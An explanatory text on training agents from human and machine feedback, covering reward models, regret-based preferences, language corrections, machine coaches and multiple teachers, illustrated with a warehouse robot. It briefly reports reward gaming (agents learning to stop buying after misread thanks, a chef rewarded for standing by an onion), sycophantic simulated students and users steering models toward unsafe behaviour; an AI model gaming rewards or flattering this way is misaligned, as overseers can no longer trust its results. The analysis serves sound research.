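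A reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that nobody has compared yet. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score them, and it played very long rallies. People therefore need to keep comparing clips as the agent changes.

Feedback can reward failures even when the agent has not found a trick like the hand's. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models as customer service agents, using simulated customers' reactions to choose which attempts to learn from. The customers could see the conversation but not the database that showed whether the agent had completed their request. A separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Performance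 collapsed after this training, but training on true outcomes also lowered the overall score, so misplaced thanks may not explain the whole decline.

In both cases, the evaluator could not see the result. A better reward model would only have predicted the mistaken approval more accurately. Suppose the packer compares clips from a camera behind the carrier. A carrier that stops at the bench without a box looks the same as one that delivers, so the packer may prefer either. The trainer should check a sample of the preferred clips against the number of boxes that arrived.

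### What do people compare?

The standard formula assumes that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute this. They propose that people prefer the clip that is closer to the best possible behaviour. They measure the shortfall as regret. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

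$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\,r(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\,\right]$$

Here $r(\sigma)$ is the reward collected in the clip and $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best policy. The logistic formula predicts a choice from the difference in regret instead of the difference in reward.

Suppose the carrier loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the bench, with no discounting. Cell 0 is then worth −4 and cell 2 is worth −2. The packer sees two clips:

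| Clip | Reward collected | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 to cell 2 | −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Cell 2 to cell 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 4 |

The reward model of preference predicts that the packer will choose each clip half the time. The regret model predicts that the packer will choose the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much more likely.

When results depend on luck, regret measures the quality of the decision, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

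Knox and colleagues tested the regret and collected-reward models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who watched a delivery van on a grid. The participants first learned what each event was worth in dollars, and the researchers removed those who misunderstood the task. The average log loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for collected reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model predicted people's choices better, but neither model predicted them well.

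The researchers also used the choices to learn rewards and then trained policies on those rewards. With about 180 choices or more, both models led to near-perfect deliveries. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. The researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the collected-reward model. Without those data, that model did worse than moving at random.

The regret model also has drawbacks. It assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which novices may be unable to do. The software must estimate the best policy's values for every candidate reward, and the experiments used only small grids.

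The choice between the models can determine whether the carrier delivers. If people compare the reward collected in clips of equal length, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes none of their answers, so their answers can't be used to distinguish the two rewards. But the addition turns −1 per step into +1, and a carrier with that reward does best by never reaching the bench. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by preventing runs from ending early, though for another reason.

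*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the software assumes they judge by reward. In the aisle, the software would learn each action's advantage under the best policy: 0 for a step right, −1 for waiting and −2 for a step left. A carrier that maximises these numbers still delivers. But if training happens to add 1.5 to each number, shuttling yields 1 per round trip for ever, so the carrier stays away from the bench. As with E-COACH, the remedy is to use runs of equal length and keep counting the extra 1.5 after the delivery.

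The trainer can also avoid the dispute over the two models by using complete runs that start in the same place. The models make the same predictions for these runs if actions have predictable results. Complete runs take longer to watch, but in a short aisle this hardly matters.

### Four uses of a sentence

The carrier drives a box to the bench while the bench is still full, and the packer says, "Wait until I've cleared the bench." The software can use the sentence in four ways:

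| Use | What the software stores | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score | −1 for moving forward from cell 3 | Works with any method that accepts praise and blame | Discards the reason and the alternative |
| A reward function | A penalty for entering cell 4 while the bench is full | Covers situations the packer has never seen | A misreading becomes the carrier's goal |
| A corrected action | "Wait" as the right choice at that moment | Provides an example to imitate | Covers only one situation |
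| Text to read next time | The sentence itself | Keeps everything the packer said and can work at once | Requires a model that understands the sentence |

All but the first also require the carrier to observe whether the bench is full.

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020) found that people can convey evaluation effectively in ordinary language. Software can still misread what they say. In another of Kongsilp's experiments, a small language model shopped for simulated users by day and trained at night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Its score started at 13 out of 100 and, when the judge knew the true outcomes, rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there.

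Kongsilp then used a separate model that judged each attempt by the user's words. Three of the five agents fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. Each had trained on one to three failed attempts in which it bought nothing and the user politely thanked it for trying, then left. From these attempts, the agents learned to stop buying.

An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. With this judge, four of five agents scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but a single misread farewell ruined the fifth. By day 60, the four had dropped to between 9 and 22. Their lessons were still accurate, but too few remained to maintain the skill. A trainer who turns words into scores should therefore count both accepted failures and the usable lessons that remain. Kongsilp wrote the rules for the simulated shoppers' reactions, so real users may be easier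 or harder to read.

*ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, uses language models to turn people's remarks into code for a reward function. The models first work out what a remark refers to, using earlier remarks and a record of what the robot did. They then break the request into stages and write a reward for each stage. The robot trains in simulation on up to three versions of the code per attempt, and the person picks the result they like best.

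The researchers tested this on 116 remarks, such as a request to slow down or to stack cubes in a different order. People were more satisfied with the robot's behaviour after 86% of the remarks. On average, the trained robots met the code's own definition of success 87% of the time. The system did better than two earlier systems when people changed what they wanted the robot to do, but not when they only corrected how it did the task.

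The success rate can be misleading. If the code ignores an unusually phrased remark and barely changes the old reward, the robot succeeds at the wrong task. One person, by contrast, chose a version with a success rate of 0. They had asked the robot to push a ball to a place beside a bin instead of carrying it, and they preferred a gentle, ineffective push to versions that carried the ball to the right place. The pushing mattered more to them than the place, but their request did not make that clear.

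ROSETTA used GPT-4o and o1-mini. Current models would probably write better code, but they would still have to guess what a remark leaves out. The method also needs a simulator and a new round of training for every remark, so it suits lasting rules better than one-off requests.

A person can correct an agent's action directly, as when a coach tells a robot to move left. Otherwise the agent has to work out the correction itself. When a shopper was dissatisfied, Kongsilp's agents tried again with the shopper's comment as a hint. If the judge accepted the second attempt, the agent trained on it with the hint removed, so that it would learn to act correctly without it. The two attempts also formed a comparison, with the second as the better one.

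A second attempt turns a complaint into an example to learn from, but only if someone can tell whether it was better than the first. Agents that made second attempts throughout, but judged their own work, averaged 52 after about six days and 5 after a year, even though they could see the user's words.

**Text to read next time.** The simplest version adds the packer's sentence to the model's instructions. Its effect lasts only as long as the sentence stays there, and a long list of old remarks can become contradictory. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, present a way to make the effect permanent. After a user replies to an answer, the software shows the same model the original request together with the reply. It then checks how likely this better-informed model would have been to write each word of the original answer. For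 word $y_i$, request $x$ and reply $o$, the training signal is

$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the words before it. Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and words with a negative signal less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers yes and adds an explanation, and the user complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the first extra word from 0.5 to 0.05, that word gets a signal of −2.3. The probability of "yes" can stay the same, so the model learns which part of the answer was wrong. A single score for the whole answer would have penalised both parts. If the user changes the subject instead, the signals are close to zero.

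Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations that contained some form of feedback. A model with 8 billion parameters improved modestly on all five tests. Its score for following instructions, for example, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A smaller model gained more on one test of general helpfulness (from 37.9% to 46.1%) but fell on difficult maths and coding questions (from 9.0% to 7.8%). When trained on unfiltered conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model gained less, and its score on the difficult questions fell slightly.

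The method adapted to individual users much faster. After only 50 replies with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, another model judged the adapted model's answers better than the original's more than 85% of the time. The model also adapted when the user's preference reversed.

This speed is also a risk, because the method learns from harmful requests as readily as from useful ones. The researchers warn that a user could steer the model towards unsafe or misleading behaviour through repeated replies. In a warehouse, a packer who keeps telling the carrier to hurry past a safety stop would be teaching it to do so. The trainer should keep safety limits outside the part of the system that learns.

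*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from training on users' conversations, including on reasoning tasks. It used a fixed set of conversations, so it did not test a model that keeps learning from the people it serves.

### Saying only how the action should have differed

A person who cannot steer a robot well may still know that it should have gone further left. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of relative feedback, in which the person gives only the direction of the improvement, not its size.

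A neural network $\phi$ learns to predict the direction from the situation $s$ and the robot's proposed action $a_0$. The software then adjusts the action in small steps:

$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \phi(s, a_k)$$

It stops when the changes become very small or it reaches a limit. Suppose a robot proposes to drive straight ahead but should turn 60° left, and each adjustment is about 20°. The network predicts "left" three times and then predicts no change, so nobody has to specify the angle.

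During training, the network adjusts the robot's actions in every second run, for a limited number of runs. As with biased action choice, the robot still learns from the task reward.

Schiavi and colleagues compared this with other guidance in two tasks, one with simulated billiards and one with a four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. A program acted as the teacher in both.

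| Task | Directions needed | Good-or-bad labels for the same result | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billiards | 500 to 1,000 | Five times as many | About the same number |
| Navigation | 350 to 500 | Almost ten times as many | 50 to 100 |

In a final test, the researchers gave all 500 labels themselves in under 40 minutes, choosing "clockwise", "anticlockwise" or "already right" each time. These labels were enough to train a policy that guided a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions.

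Directions also helped repair a trained policy. A sensor misaligned by 15° cut the robot's success rate from 93% to 72%, and 500 labels raised it to 82%. With about the same number of labels, the robot learned to pass obstacles on a chosen side 96% of the time.

The method failed when the robot moved to a very different building. Feedback changed its success rate there from 68% to 65% with adjustments of up to 60°. With adjustments of up to 180°, the rate fell to 61% and collisions rose from 4% to 21%. A planning program that could make the same large adjustments reached 93%, so the failure came from the learned network. Relative feedback is therefore good for fine-tuning a policy but poor for replacing one. It also needs actions that lie on a scale, such as speed or angle, so "more to the left" does not help a robot choose which of two boxes to fetch.

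### Combining instruction with evaluation

Teachers rarely give only one kind of feedback. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, by Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, describes a learner that accepts both instructions and evaluations. It estimates a reward for each type of place and works out a policy from these estimates. If the teacher names the right action, the learner adjusts its estimates to make the policy more likely to choose that action. If the teacher gives a score, the learner makes the action it just took more or less likely, in proportion to the score.

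They tested it on a grid with a goal and some forbidden cells, using simulated teachers that switched between the two kinds of feedback at random. More instruction tended to keep the learner out of forbidden cells, while more evaluation tended to help it reach the goal. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation was the best compromise, but the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

Human teachers choose when to instruct and when to evaluate, so the 70/30 mix should not be treated as a target for them. Scores worked well when they compared the latest action with ideal behaviour, but not when they depended on the learner's current policy and its long-term consequences, because the learner treated them as evaluations of its last action alone. The software should therefore store instructions and evaluations separately and interpret each with its own feedback model.

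### Choosing a kind of feedback

The trainer should first find out whether the teacher can judge the result. If not, the trainer should show the teacher the outcome, or rely on the task reward until that is possible. After that, the choice depends on what the teacher can do and how much time they have:

| What the teacher can do | With a few minutes | With an hour or more |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task well with the learner's controls | Take over when the learner gets stuck | Record demonstrations, then take over during practice |
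| Explain what was wrong | Give a sentence for the model to read next time | Turn lasting rules into a reward function and check the resulting behaviour |
| Say which way an action should change | Correct the few actions that matter most | Label about 500 actions with directions |
| Only recognise the better result | Compare about ten well-chosen pairs of runs | Compare several hundred pairs, spread over the whole of training |

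If several rows apply, the trainer should start with the highest row the learner can use. A carrier without a language model cannot read a sentence, and one without a simulator may have nowhere safe to train on a new reward. A packer who drives badly but knows the work could tell the carrier during the shift to wait for a clear bench, then compare a few complete runs at the end of the day.

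## Using other machines as teachers

The packer cannot watch the carrier all day, but another machine can. A robot that already knows the aisle could advise a new carrier, or a general AI model could watch the camera and tell a stuck carrier what to do next. This is worth trying when the learner needs more feedback than people have time to give, provided someone can check the learner's results without relying on the teacher.

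### Advice on a budget

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied a trained agent that teaches a beginner. The teacher watches its pupil practise and can tell it which action to take, but only a fixed number of times. They limited the advice partly because they hoped such agents would one day teach people, who have little patience for constant instruction. The teacher has no access to the pupil's internal workings. The pupil tries the advised action as it would any exploratory one, and learns from the reward that follows.

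They compared four ways to spend the budget:

| Method | When the teacher gives advice |
|---|---|
| Early advising | In the first situations the pupil meets |
| Importance advising | When the choice of action matters a lot |
| Mistake correcting | When the choice matters and the pupil has announced a wrong action |
| Predictive advising | When the choice matters and the teacher expects a wrong action |

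The teacher measures how much a choice matters by the gap between the best and worst action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In cell 2 of an empty aisle, moving forward is worth 0.9 and moving back 0.729, so the gap is 0.171. If the second robot is passing through cell 3, and a collision scores −1 and ends the run, moving forward is worth −1 and waiting is worth 0.81, so the gap is 1.81. A teacher with a threshold of 0.5 would give advice only in the second case. With mistake correcting, it would stay silent there too if the carrier was already planning to wait.

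Torrey and Taylor tested the methods on Pac-Man, with a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice (about half the moves in one well-played game), and on the hill-climbing car, with a budget of 100. Mistake correcting generally worked best. In Pac-Man, importance advising was slightly better than early advising, and for one type of pupil early advising was no better than no advice. Predictive advising worked well in Pac-Man, where teachers usually predicted about 80% of the pupil's moves. For the car, they predicted only about half, and predictive advising was usually no better than early advising.

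The comparison slightly favours the selective methods, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, while early advising has no threshold to tune.

A teacher can also help a pupil that will eventually outperform it. Some Pac-Man agents had a less useful description of the game and reached only about 2,600 points, compared with 3,800 for the others. These weaker agents still helped the stronger type of pupil when they concentrated their advice on its mistakes. They helped most when they used up their advice quickly, before the pupil overtook them.

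Early advising is still a sensible baseline for agents with large neural networks. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives two reasons: early experience has the most influence on what such agents learn, and a pupil that follows its teacher without a break is more likely to reach situations it would rarely find alone. For example, if the bench were in cell 40, then 40 consecutive hints would get the carrier there, while scattered hints might never do so.

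### Agents that learn when to advise

Torrey and Taylor's teachers had already mastered the task, but in a new team there may be no expert. Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had two beginners learn to advise each other. In their method, LeCTR, each agent has one policy for the task, one for deciding whether to ask for advice, and one for deciding whether to answer and with which action. Training alternates between two phases:

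1. The agents learn the task from scratch, using their current advising policies.
2. The software improves the advising policies by rewarding advice that helped the pupil learn.

Omidshafiei and colleagues tried the obvious reward for a teacher, which is the task reward that follows its advice. The teachers always recommended the best action. The team scored well while the advice lasted, but the pupils did badly on their own because they had never explored the alternatives.

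They then tried six measures of the pupil's learning. The best gave the teacher 1 point whenever the pupil's own estimate of future reward passed a threshold. The table shows the final performance in two games where the agents had to reach opposite ends of a hallway or a room:

| Method | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Early advising | 0 | 0 |
| Importance advising | 0.67 | 0.57 |
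| LeCTR with the best measure | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Omidshafiei and colleagues attribute the zeros for early advising to too much advice. The measure used to reward teachers also mattered a great deal. Improvement in the team's actual performance was a noisy measure, and rewarding teachers for it led to scores of only 0.25 and 0.11, worse than no teaching.

A follow-up, *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* (2019), explains part of the difficulty. The teacher also faces a credit assignment problem, because the pupil learns from a batch of advice received at different times and it is hard to tell which piece helped.

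In another test, the two agents numbered their moves differently, so one agent's "up" was the other's "left". Importance advising failed completely, because each teacher recommended moves in its own numbering. LeCTR still worked, because its teachers learned which advice helped their particular pupil. The same confusion can arise in the aisle if the packer faces the carrier and calls "left".

LeCTR is harder to use when the pupil is a person, because its teachers need to see the pupil's action values and a person, unlike a robot, cannot transmit them. Early, importance and predictive advising only require the teacher to watch the pupil, although Torrey and Taylor did not test them on people.

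### CoachSI: naming the next step

A machine can be a useful teacher even if it cannot do the task. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to coach robots in a simulated kitchen. The model only names the next step, whereas a person who takes over the controls moves the robot directly.

The two robot policies in the study completed 79.2% and 86.2% of tasks that needed a single skill, but they often stalled partway through longer tasks. A stalled robot that kept its original instruction made no further progress in 97% of attempts. When a program with access to the simulator's data named the correct next step, robots completed that step 4.6 times as often. A vision-language model given only the camera images produced 91% of this gain.

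The starting rate was only about 3%, so even after a 4.6-fold increase, the robot completed no step in about 87% of attempts. The missing instruction therefore explains some of the stalls but not most of them.

To turn the coach's help into a lasting improvement, Tao and colleagues used this procedure with one of the two policies:

1. List the steps of each task in the wording the robot already knows. For warming a croissant, these are placing it in the pan and turning on the burner.
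2. Let the robot attempt the task. Before each short series of movements, the coach picks the first unfinished step, which replaces the robot's instruction.
3. Keep only the runs in which the robot completed the whole task.
4. In those recordings, replace the coach's instructions with the original one.
5. Train the robot on these runs together with human demonstrations, then let it work without the coach.

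The relabelling in step 4 matters because the robot will later receive only the original instruction. Without relabelling, training raised success to 51.7% instead of 59.3%. Training changed only the part of the policy that predicts what will happen next, not the part that produces movements, so the robot learned when to use its existing skills but gained no new ones.

The table shows success on 18 long tasks in kitchens that the robot had not trained in. All the trained versions used the same amount of data and differed only in where a fifth of it came from.

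| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Original robot, alone | 47.4% |
| Original robot with the coach present | 41.9% |
| Trained on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Trained on its own unaided successes | 51.9% |
| Trained on runs coached from camera images | 56.8% |
| Trained on runs coached from a text description of the simulator's state | 59.3% |

The 56.8% figure better indicates what might be possible in a real kitchen, because a real coach would not receive a perfect description of every object. The comparison with human demonstrations does not show that a model coaches better than a person, because the people gave ordinary demonstrations rather than taking over where the robot stalled.

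The drop to 41.9% shows that a coach that produces good training data can still hurt the robot's performance in use. Tao and colleagues explain that the coach helped in some runs but redirected others that the robot would have completed alone. With the coach, the robot succeeded in 28.7% of the runs it had failed alone. Together with the overall success rates, this implies that the coach rescued about 15 of every 100 runs and spoiled about 21, though some of these outcomes may have changed by chance. The software discards spoiled runs when it collects training data, but in use they count as failures.

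In a separate test, the robot succeeded less often when told the wrong step than when given the unchanged instruction. The coach had many chances to make this mistake, because the software called it an average of 43 times per run, whether or not the robot was stuck. Torrey and Taylor's results suggest that a coach that gave advice only after the robot stalled might do less harm, but Tao and colleagues did not test one.

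The coach can choose only from the list of steps. If the second robot has parked in front of the stove and the list does not include "wait for the other robot", no choice will be right.

### Learning to Coach

CoachSI's coach receives no training, but in *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the coach and left the pupil unchanged. The coach and pupil started as copies of the same small language model. The pupil attempts a problem, the coach reads the attempt and writes notes, and the pupil tries again with the notes. The coach receives a reward of 1 if the second attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails.

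For each first attempt, the coach writes eight sets of notes, and the pupil tries again with each set. If two sets lead to success, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes notes like those two more likely and notes like the other six less likely. Nobody has to write example feedback or define good advice.

One of the tasks was FrozenLake, a text game in which the pupil crosses a 3 × 3 grid without falling into either of two holes. The researchers left out some of the instructions, so the pupil had to discover them by playing. In Sokoban, it pushes a box onto a target. The table shows success rates, with the size of the pupil in billions of parameters:

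| Task and pupil | First attempt, alone | Second attempt after rereading the first | Second attempt with an untrained coach | Second attempt with a trained coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 1.7 | 7.4% | 36.5% | 23.4% | 65.4% |
| Sokoban, 4 | 3.8% | 10.6% | 7.6% | 23.6% |
| Mathematics, 1.7 | 61.4% | 54.3% | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, 4 | 67.7% | 71.4% | 74.4% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics, 8 | 75.8% | 77.8% | 81.9% | 82.9% |

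In both games, the pupil did worse with an untrained coach than when it reread its first attempt without one. In mathematics, the untrained coach already helped, and training it added only 1 to 4 points. Chen and colleagues point out that a maths problem contains all the information the pupil needs, while the games have hidden rules that the coach must work out.

In mathematics, coach models of different sizes led to similar results with the same pupil model. The pupil's ability mattered much more, so a small, cheap model may be enough to coach a larger one.

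#### Did the pupil learn anything general?

These results come from second attempts at the same problem or map. One of the published notes for FrozenLake only lists the moves that solve one map. A note like that is useful if the carrier will face exactly the same aisle again, but it contains no general guidance about aisles.

Chen and colleagues therefore trained other coaches by giving the pupil each coach's notes on different maps and rewarding the coach for the pupil's average success there. These notes helped much more on other maps than notes from the first kind of coach. However, the test was not very demanding. If the start and goal are always in opposite corners, as in the published examples, there are at most 21 ways to place two holes on the grid, so the coach had almost certainly seen every layout in training.

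Even notes meant to be general can contain bad advice. One published example recommends moving down, right, right, then down, and describes this route as free of obstacles. On the map from the other published note, the third move leads into a hole.

In mathematics, notes from one problem often made the pupil worse at others. With a trained coach, accuracy on other problems fell from 64.4% to 51.3% for the smallest pupil and from 71.0% to 63.7% for the middle-sized one, but rose by about one point for the largest. A trainer should therefore delete notes about a single case afterwards, or at least record where they apply.

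### What a machine coach cannot fix

CoachSI and Learning to Coach both had a reliable way to check whether the pupil had succeeded. Coaching is much less dependable when another model has to judge whether it succeeded.

*Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) studied a software agent that reads large codebases and answers questions about them, such as how a feature works. In 24 runs with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a panel of models read the agent's work as it progressed. A coach used their reports to decide whether to let the agent continue, give it a hint or reject its conclusion.

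With coaching, the agent took 2.5 times as many turns and opened 3.4 times as many files as it did without coaching. But its conclusions were less well supported by the code, with a median support score of about 0.68, compared with about 0.85 to 0.95 without coaching. The first part of each coached run looked much like an uncoached run. After that, the agent mostly submitted conclusions and replaced them when they were rejected, and it read less carefully.

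The study shows that rejecting an answer does not give the agent the ability to find a better one. After a limited number of rejections, the trainer should send the case to a person. The study does not show that live coaching always fails, because it used one older model and one coach design, and models also produced the scores.

Coaching between tasks looks more promising. In *From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GPT-5.2 kept a memory of past tasks and turned useful experience into reusable procedures. When the agent failed in training, a model from Anthropic's Claude Opus series wrote feedback as its mentor. The mentor was instructed to act like an experienced human coach, explain the cause of the failure and give a general principle, but not the answer. The agent then worked on test tasks without the mentor.

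The mentor raised success on office-style knowledge work from 53.45% to 67.24% and on software engineering from 53.85% to 61.54%. Gains in programming exercises and information retrieval were small, and mathematics stayed at 47%. The tests were also small, as the percentages are consistent with 58 knowledge tasks and 26 software tasks, which would make the gains eight and two extra successes. Tang and colleagues suggest that the agent's problem in mathematics was exact correctness, which advice about procedure does little to improve.

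#### Errors that teacher and pupil share

A machine's feedback is less useful if it comes from the same model that produced the work being judged. *MyMentorLLM* (2026) describes a simulation of psychotherapy training in which language models play the patient, the trainee and the mentor. The mentor's feedback improved the trainee's diagnoses in five of seven conditions, but made them worse in the two with the smallest models. In most sessions, the same model played all three roles, so a bias in that model could affect the patient's symptoms, the trainee's diagnosis and the mentor's verdict.

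Chen and colleagues also used one model as both coach and pupil, but they judged the advice by the game's result or an answer key, so the coach got no reward for a mistaken belief that led to failure. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) extends coaching to tasks without a checkable answer. A model that would otherwise only give a score writes guidance for the pupil instead. The guidance contains more information than a score, but nothing outside the model corrects its misjudgements.

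A teacher from a different developer may help, though models often learn from much of the same text. A physical measurement, such as the number of boxes on the bench, is a safer check than agreement between two models.

#### Whose wishes does the feedback express?

Tang and colleagues call their mentor's messages "simulated human feedback", but the study included no human mentors for comparison. The mentor also saw the result of the automatic check, which a packer might not know, and wrote its remarks in the format of the agent's memory. The experiment shows that detailed explanations of failure can help an agent, but not what people would have told it.

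When a packer says "not there", the reason may be a preference that no automatic check covers, such as keeping the left end of the bench clear. A model that checks only for successful delivery would still give the carrier positive feedback. If software records both messages as "feedback", the model's frequent approval can outweigh the packer's single objection.

The software should therefore keep the machine teacher's feedback separate from the packer's, and should not let the machine teacher overrule a preference the packer has expressed. The machine teacher can help the carrier learn how to reach the bench, but the packer should decide what may go on it.

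### Testing a machine teacher before relying on it

The trainer should test the teacher with the pupil it will teach, because a simulated pupil is a poor substitute. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models played students with a particular misconception and then received feedback. They responded almost identically whether the feedback addressed their misconception, addressed a different one or contained nothing specific. They seemed to abandon the role and solve the problem again. With pupils like these, a teacher that misunderstood every mistake would look about as good as one that diagnosed each correctly.

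A useful first test compares different messages in the same situation. The trainer can save a point at which the carrier is stuck and restart it from there with each of these:

| Message | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| The original instruction | How often the carrier recovers without help |
| The same instruction in other words | Whether any change of wording helps |
| The correct next step | How much the right advice can help at best |
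| A plausible wrong step | How much damage a wrong hint can do |
| The teacher's own choice | How much of the possible benefit the teacher delivers |

If the correct step does not help, the carrier probably lacks a skill, and a person should demonstrate it. If the correct and wrong steps have the same effect, the carrier is not using the content of the advice.

The second test compares pairs of complete runs from the same starting point, one with the teacher and one without. The trainer should count rescued and spoiled runs separately, because they can cancel out in an average. If a teacher rescues many runs but spoils more, like the one in CoachSI, the trainer should use it only to help collect training data.

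As with human coaching, the third test comes after training, with the teacher switched off. It should use new situations, and the carrier should beat one that spent as long practising on its own successes. If the pupil is a language model, it should beat one that reread its own attempts. The measure of success must come from the task or from people, never from the teacher's scores.

Finally, the packer should review a sample of the teacher's messages, including some from cases where the packer doesn't want the box delivered. The trainer could put a box in the carrier's hands while the bench is full and see whether the teacher tells the carrier to wait. All these tests need repeating when either model changes, because advice that helps one pupil may mislead another.

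## Handling several teachers and several learners

Suppose ten packers now share the bench over the week, and the warehouse has bought more carrier robots. The software has to work out which robot a remark is about and which packer to believe when two disagree. The trainer also has to decide which robot gets a coach's limited time.

### Which agent does a remark concern?

The surest remedy is to have the teacher say which robot the feedback is about. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study comparisons with a separate preference label for each agent. A packer who watches two recordings could then say that the carrier did better in the first and the other robot did better in the second. However, the number of questions grows with the number of robots, and a busy packer would rather just say what went wrong.

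Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, let people comment freely and leave the sorting to a language model. They tested this in a simulated kitchen where three agents have to chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver a salad. The method works as follows:

1. **Pause training.** The agents practise for hundreds of rounds, then stop. This happens at most five times in the whole of training.
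2. **Show a recording.** A person watches a video of the agents' current behaviour and comments in ordinary words.
3. **Assign the comment.** The language model splits the comment into parts and sends each part to one agent or to all of them.
4. **Build a reward.** The model picks a template and fills in the details. There are templates for getting close to something, taking a particular action and reaching a particular state, among others. The comment that "the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion" becomes a penalty equal to that chef's distance from the onion.
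5. **Give it a weight.** The software adds the new reward to the agent's existing ones, shrinks the older weights and rescales them all to add up to 1.
6. **Check the result.** After more training, the software compares the agents' return on the original task with their return before the comment. It raises the weight of the newest reward by a fixed amount if the return went up, and lowers it otherwise.

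The table shows average returns on one kitchen layout, where a wall forces the agents to pass ingredients to each other.

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Comments turned straight into rewards | 45.3 |
| Comments sorted by the language model, without weight adjustment | 68.7 |
| Full method | 102.7 |
| One round of comments, at the start of training | 43.1 |

Each figure is an average of only three runs, though the gaps are larger than the spread between runs. The final return is less certain. Another table in the paper gives a return of 164.8 after 400 of the 1,000 rounds of training, with the later cells blank and no explanation of the difference. One figure may be an average over a longer period and the other a snapshot. A correct salad earns 200 points, so a return of 102.7 would mean that the agents delivered one about half the time, and 164.8 about three quarters of the time.

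#### Where the weights can go wrong

The three agents share one task reward, so the check in step 6 gives the same result for every comment from the same pause. If the carrier gets a good comment and the second robot a bad one, and deliveries rise, both comments gain weight. The agents also improve through practice alone, so a useless comment will often gain weight. A trainer can avoid both problems by changing one robot's reward at a time and training a second copy of the team without the change.

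As written, the published algorithm shrinks the weight of the original task reward along with the other older weights. With a decay factor of 0.9 and no other adjustments, the task reward's share falls from 1 to 0.64 after the first comment and to 0.14 after the fifth. Holding its weight constant would be safer.

The distance template has its own weakness, because a chef who gets the onion reward does well by standing next to the onion for the rest of the run. The trainer can prevent this by using the distance as a potential, as in reward shaping, instead of as a penalty at every step.

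#### Bad comments and substitute teachers

To test the method with poor feedback, Wang and colleagues told the agents that they had made the salads successfully and had nothing to improve, when they were actually coordinating badly. Returns stayed only slightly below those of agents trained without comments. But such a comment contains no instruction, so the language model has little to turn into a harmful reward. Telling the wrong chef to fetch the onion could do more damage. The paper's proof that bad comments do little harm assumes that errors cancel out on average, which fails if the language model keeps confusing the same two agents.

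The published prompt could easily cause such confusion, because it numbers the chefs from 1 to 3 but its example reply starts with agent 0. A model that copies the example could send every comment to the wrong chef, and a low return would be the only sign of the error.

They also tried replacing the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, which saw one frame of the video per second. The human commenter pointed out that the agents had picked the wrong ingredient, whereas the model gave vague advice about improving coordination, and its comments helped little. Current models are much better at interpreting video, so this result is weak evidence of how they would perform.

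### Which teacher to believe

Suppose one packer judges the carrier's moves correctly 90% of the time, and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first approves of a step to the right, and the other two disapprove. A majority vote would reject the step, even though the evidence favours it.

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extend the Advise algorithm to several teachers by multiplying their evidence. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, this gives

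$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \prod_n \left(\frac{C_n}{1 - C_n}\right)^{\Delta_n}$$

Here $C_n$ and $\Delta_n$ are the accuracy and net approvals of teacher $n$. The reliable packer contributes a factor of $0.9/0.1 = 9$ to the odds, and each of the other two contributes a factor of $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ on the opposite side. The odds that the step is right are therefore $9 / (1.5 \times 1.5) = 4$, a probability of 80%. It would take six of the weaker packers to outvote the reliable one.

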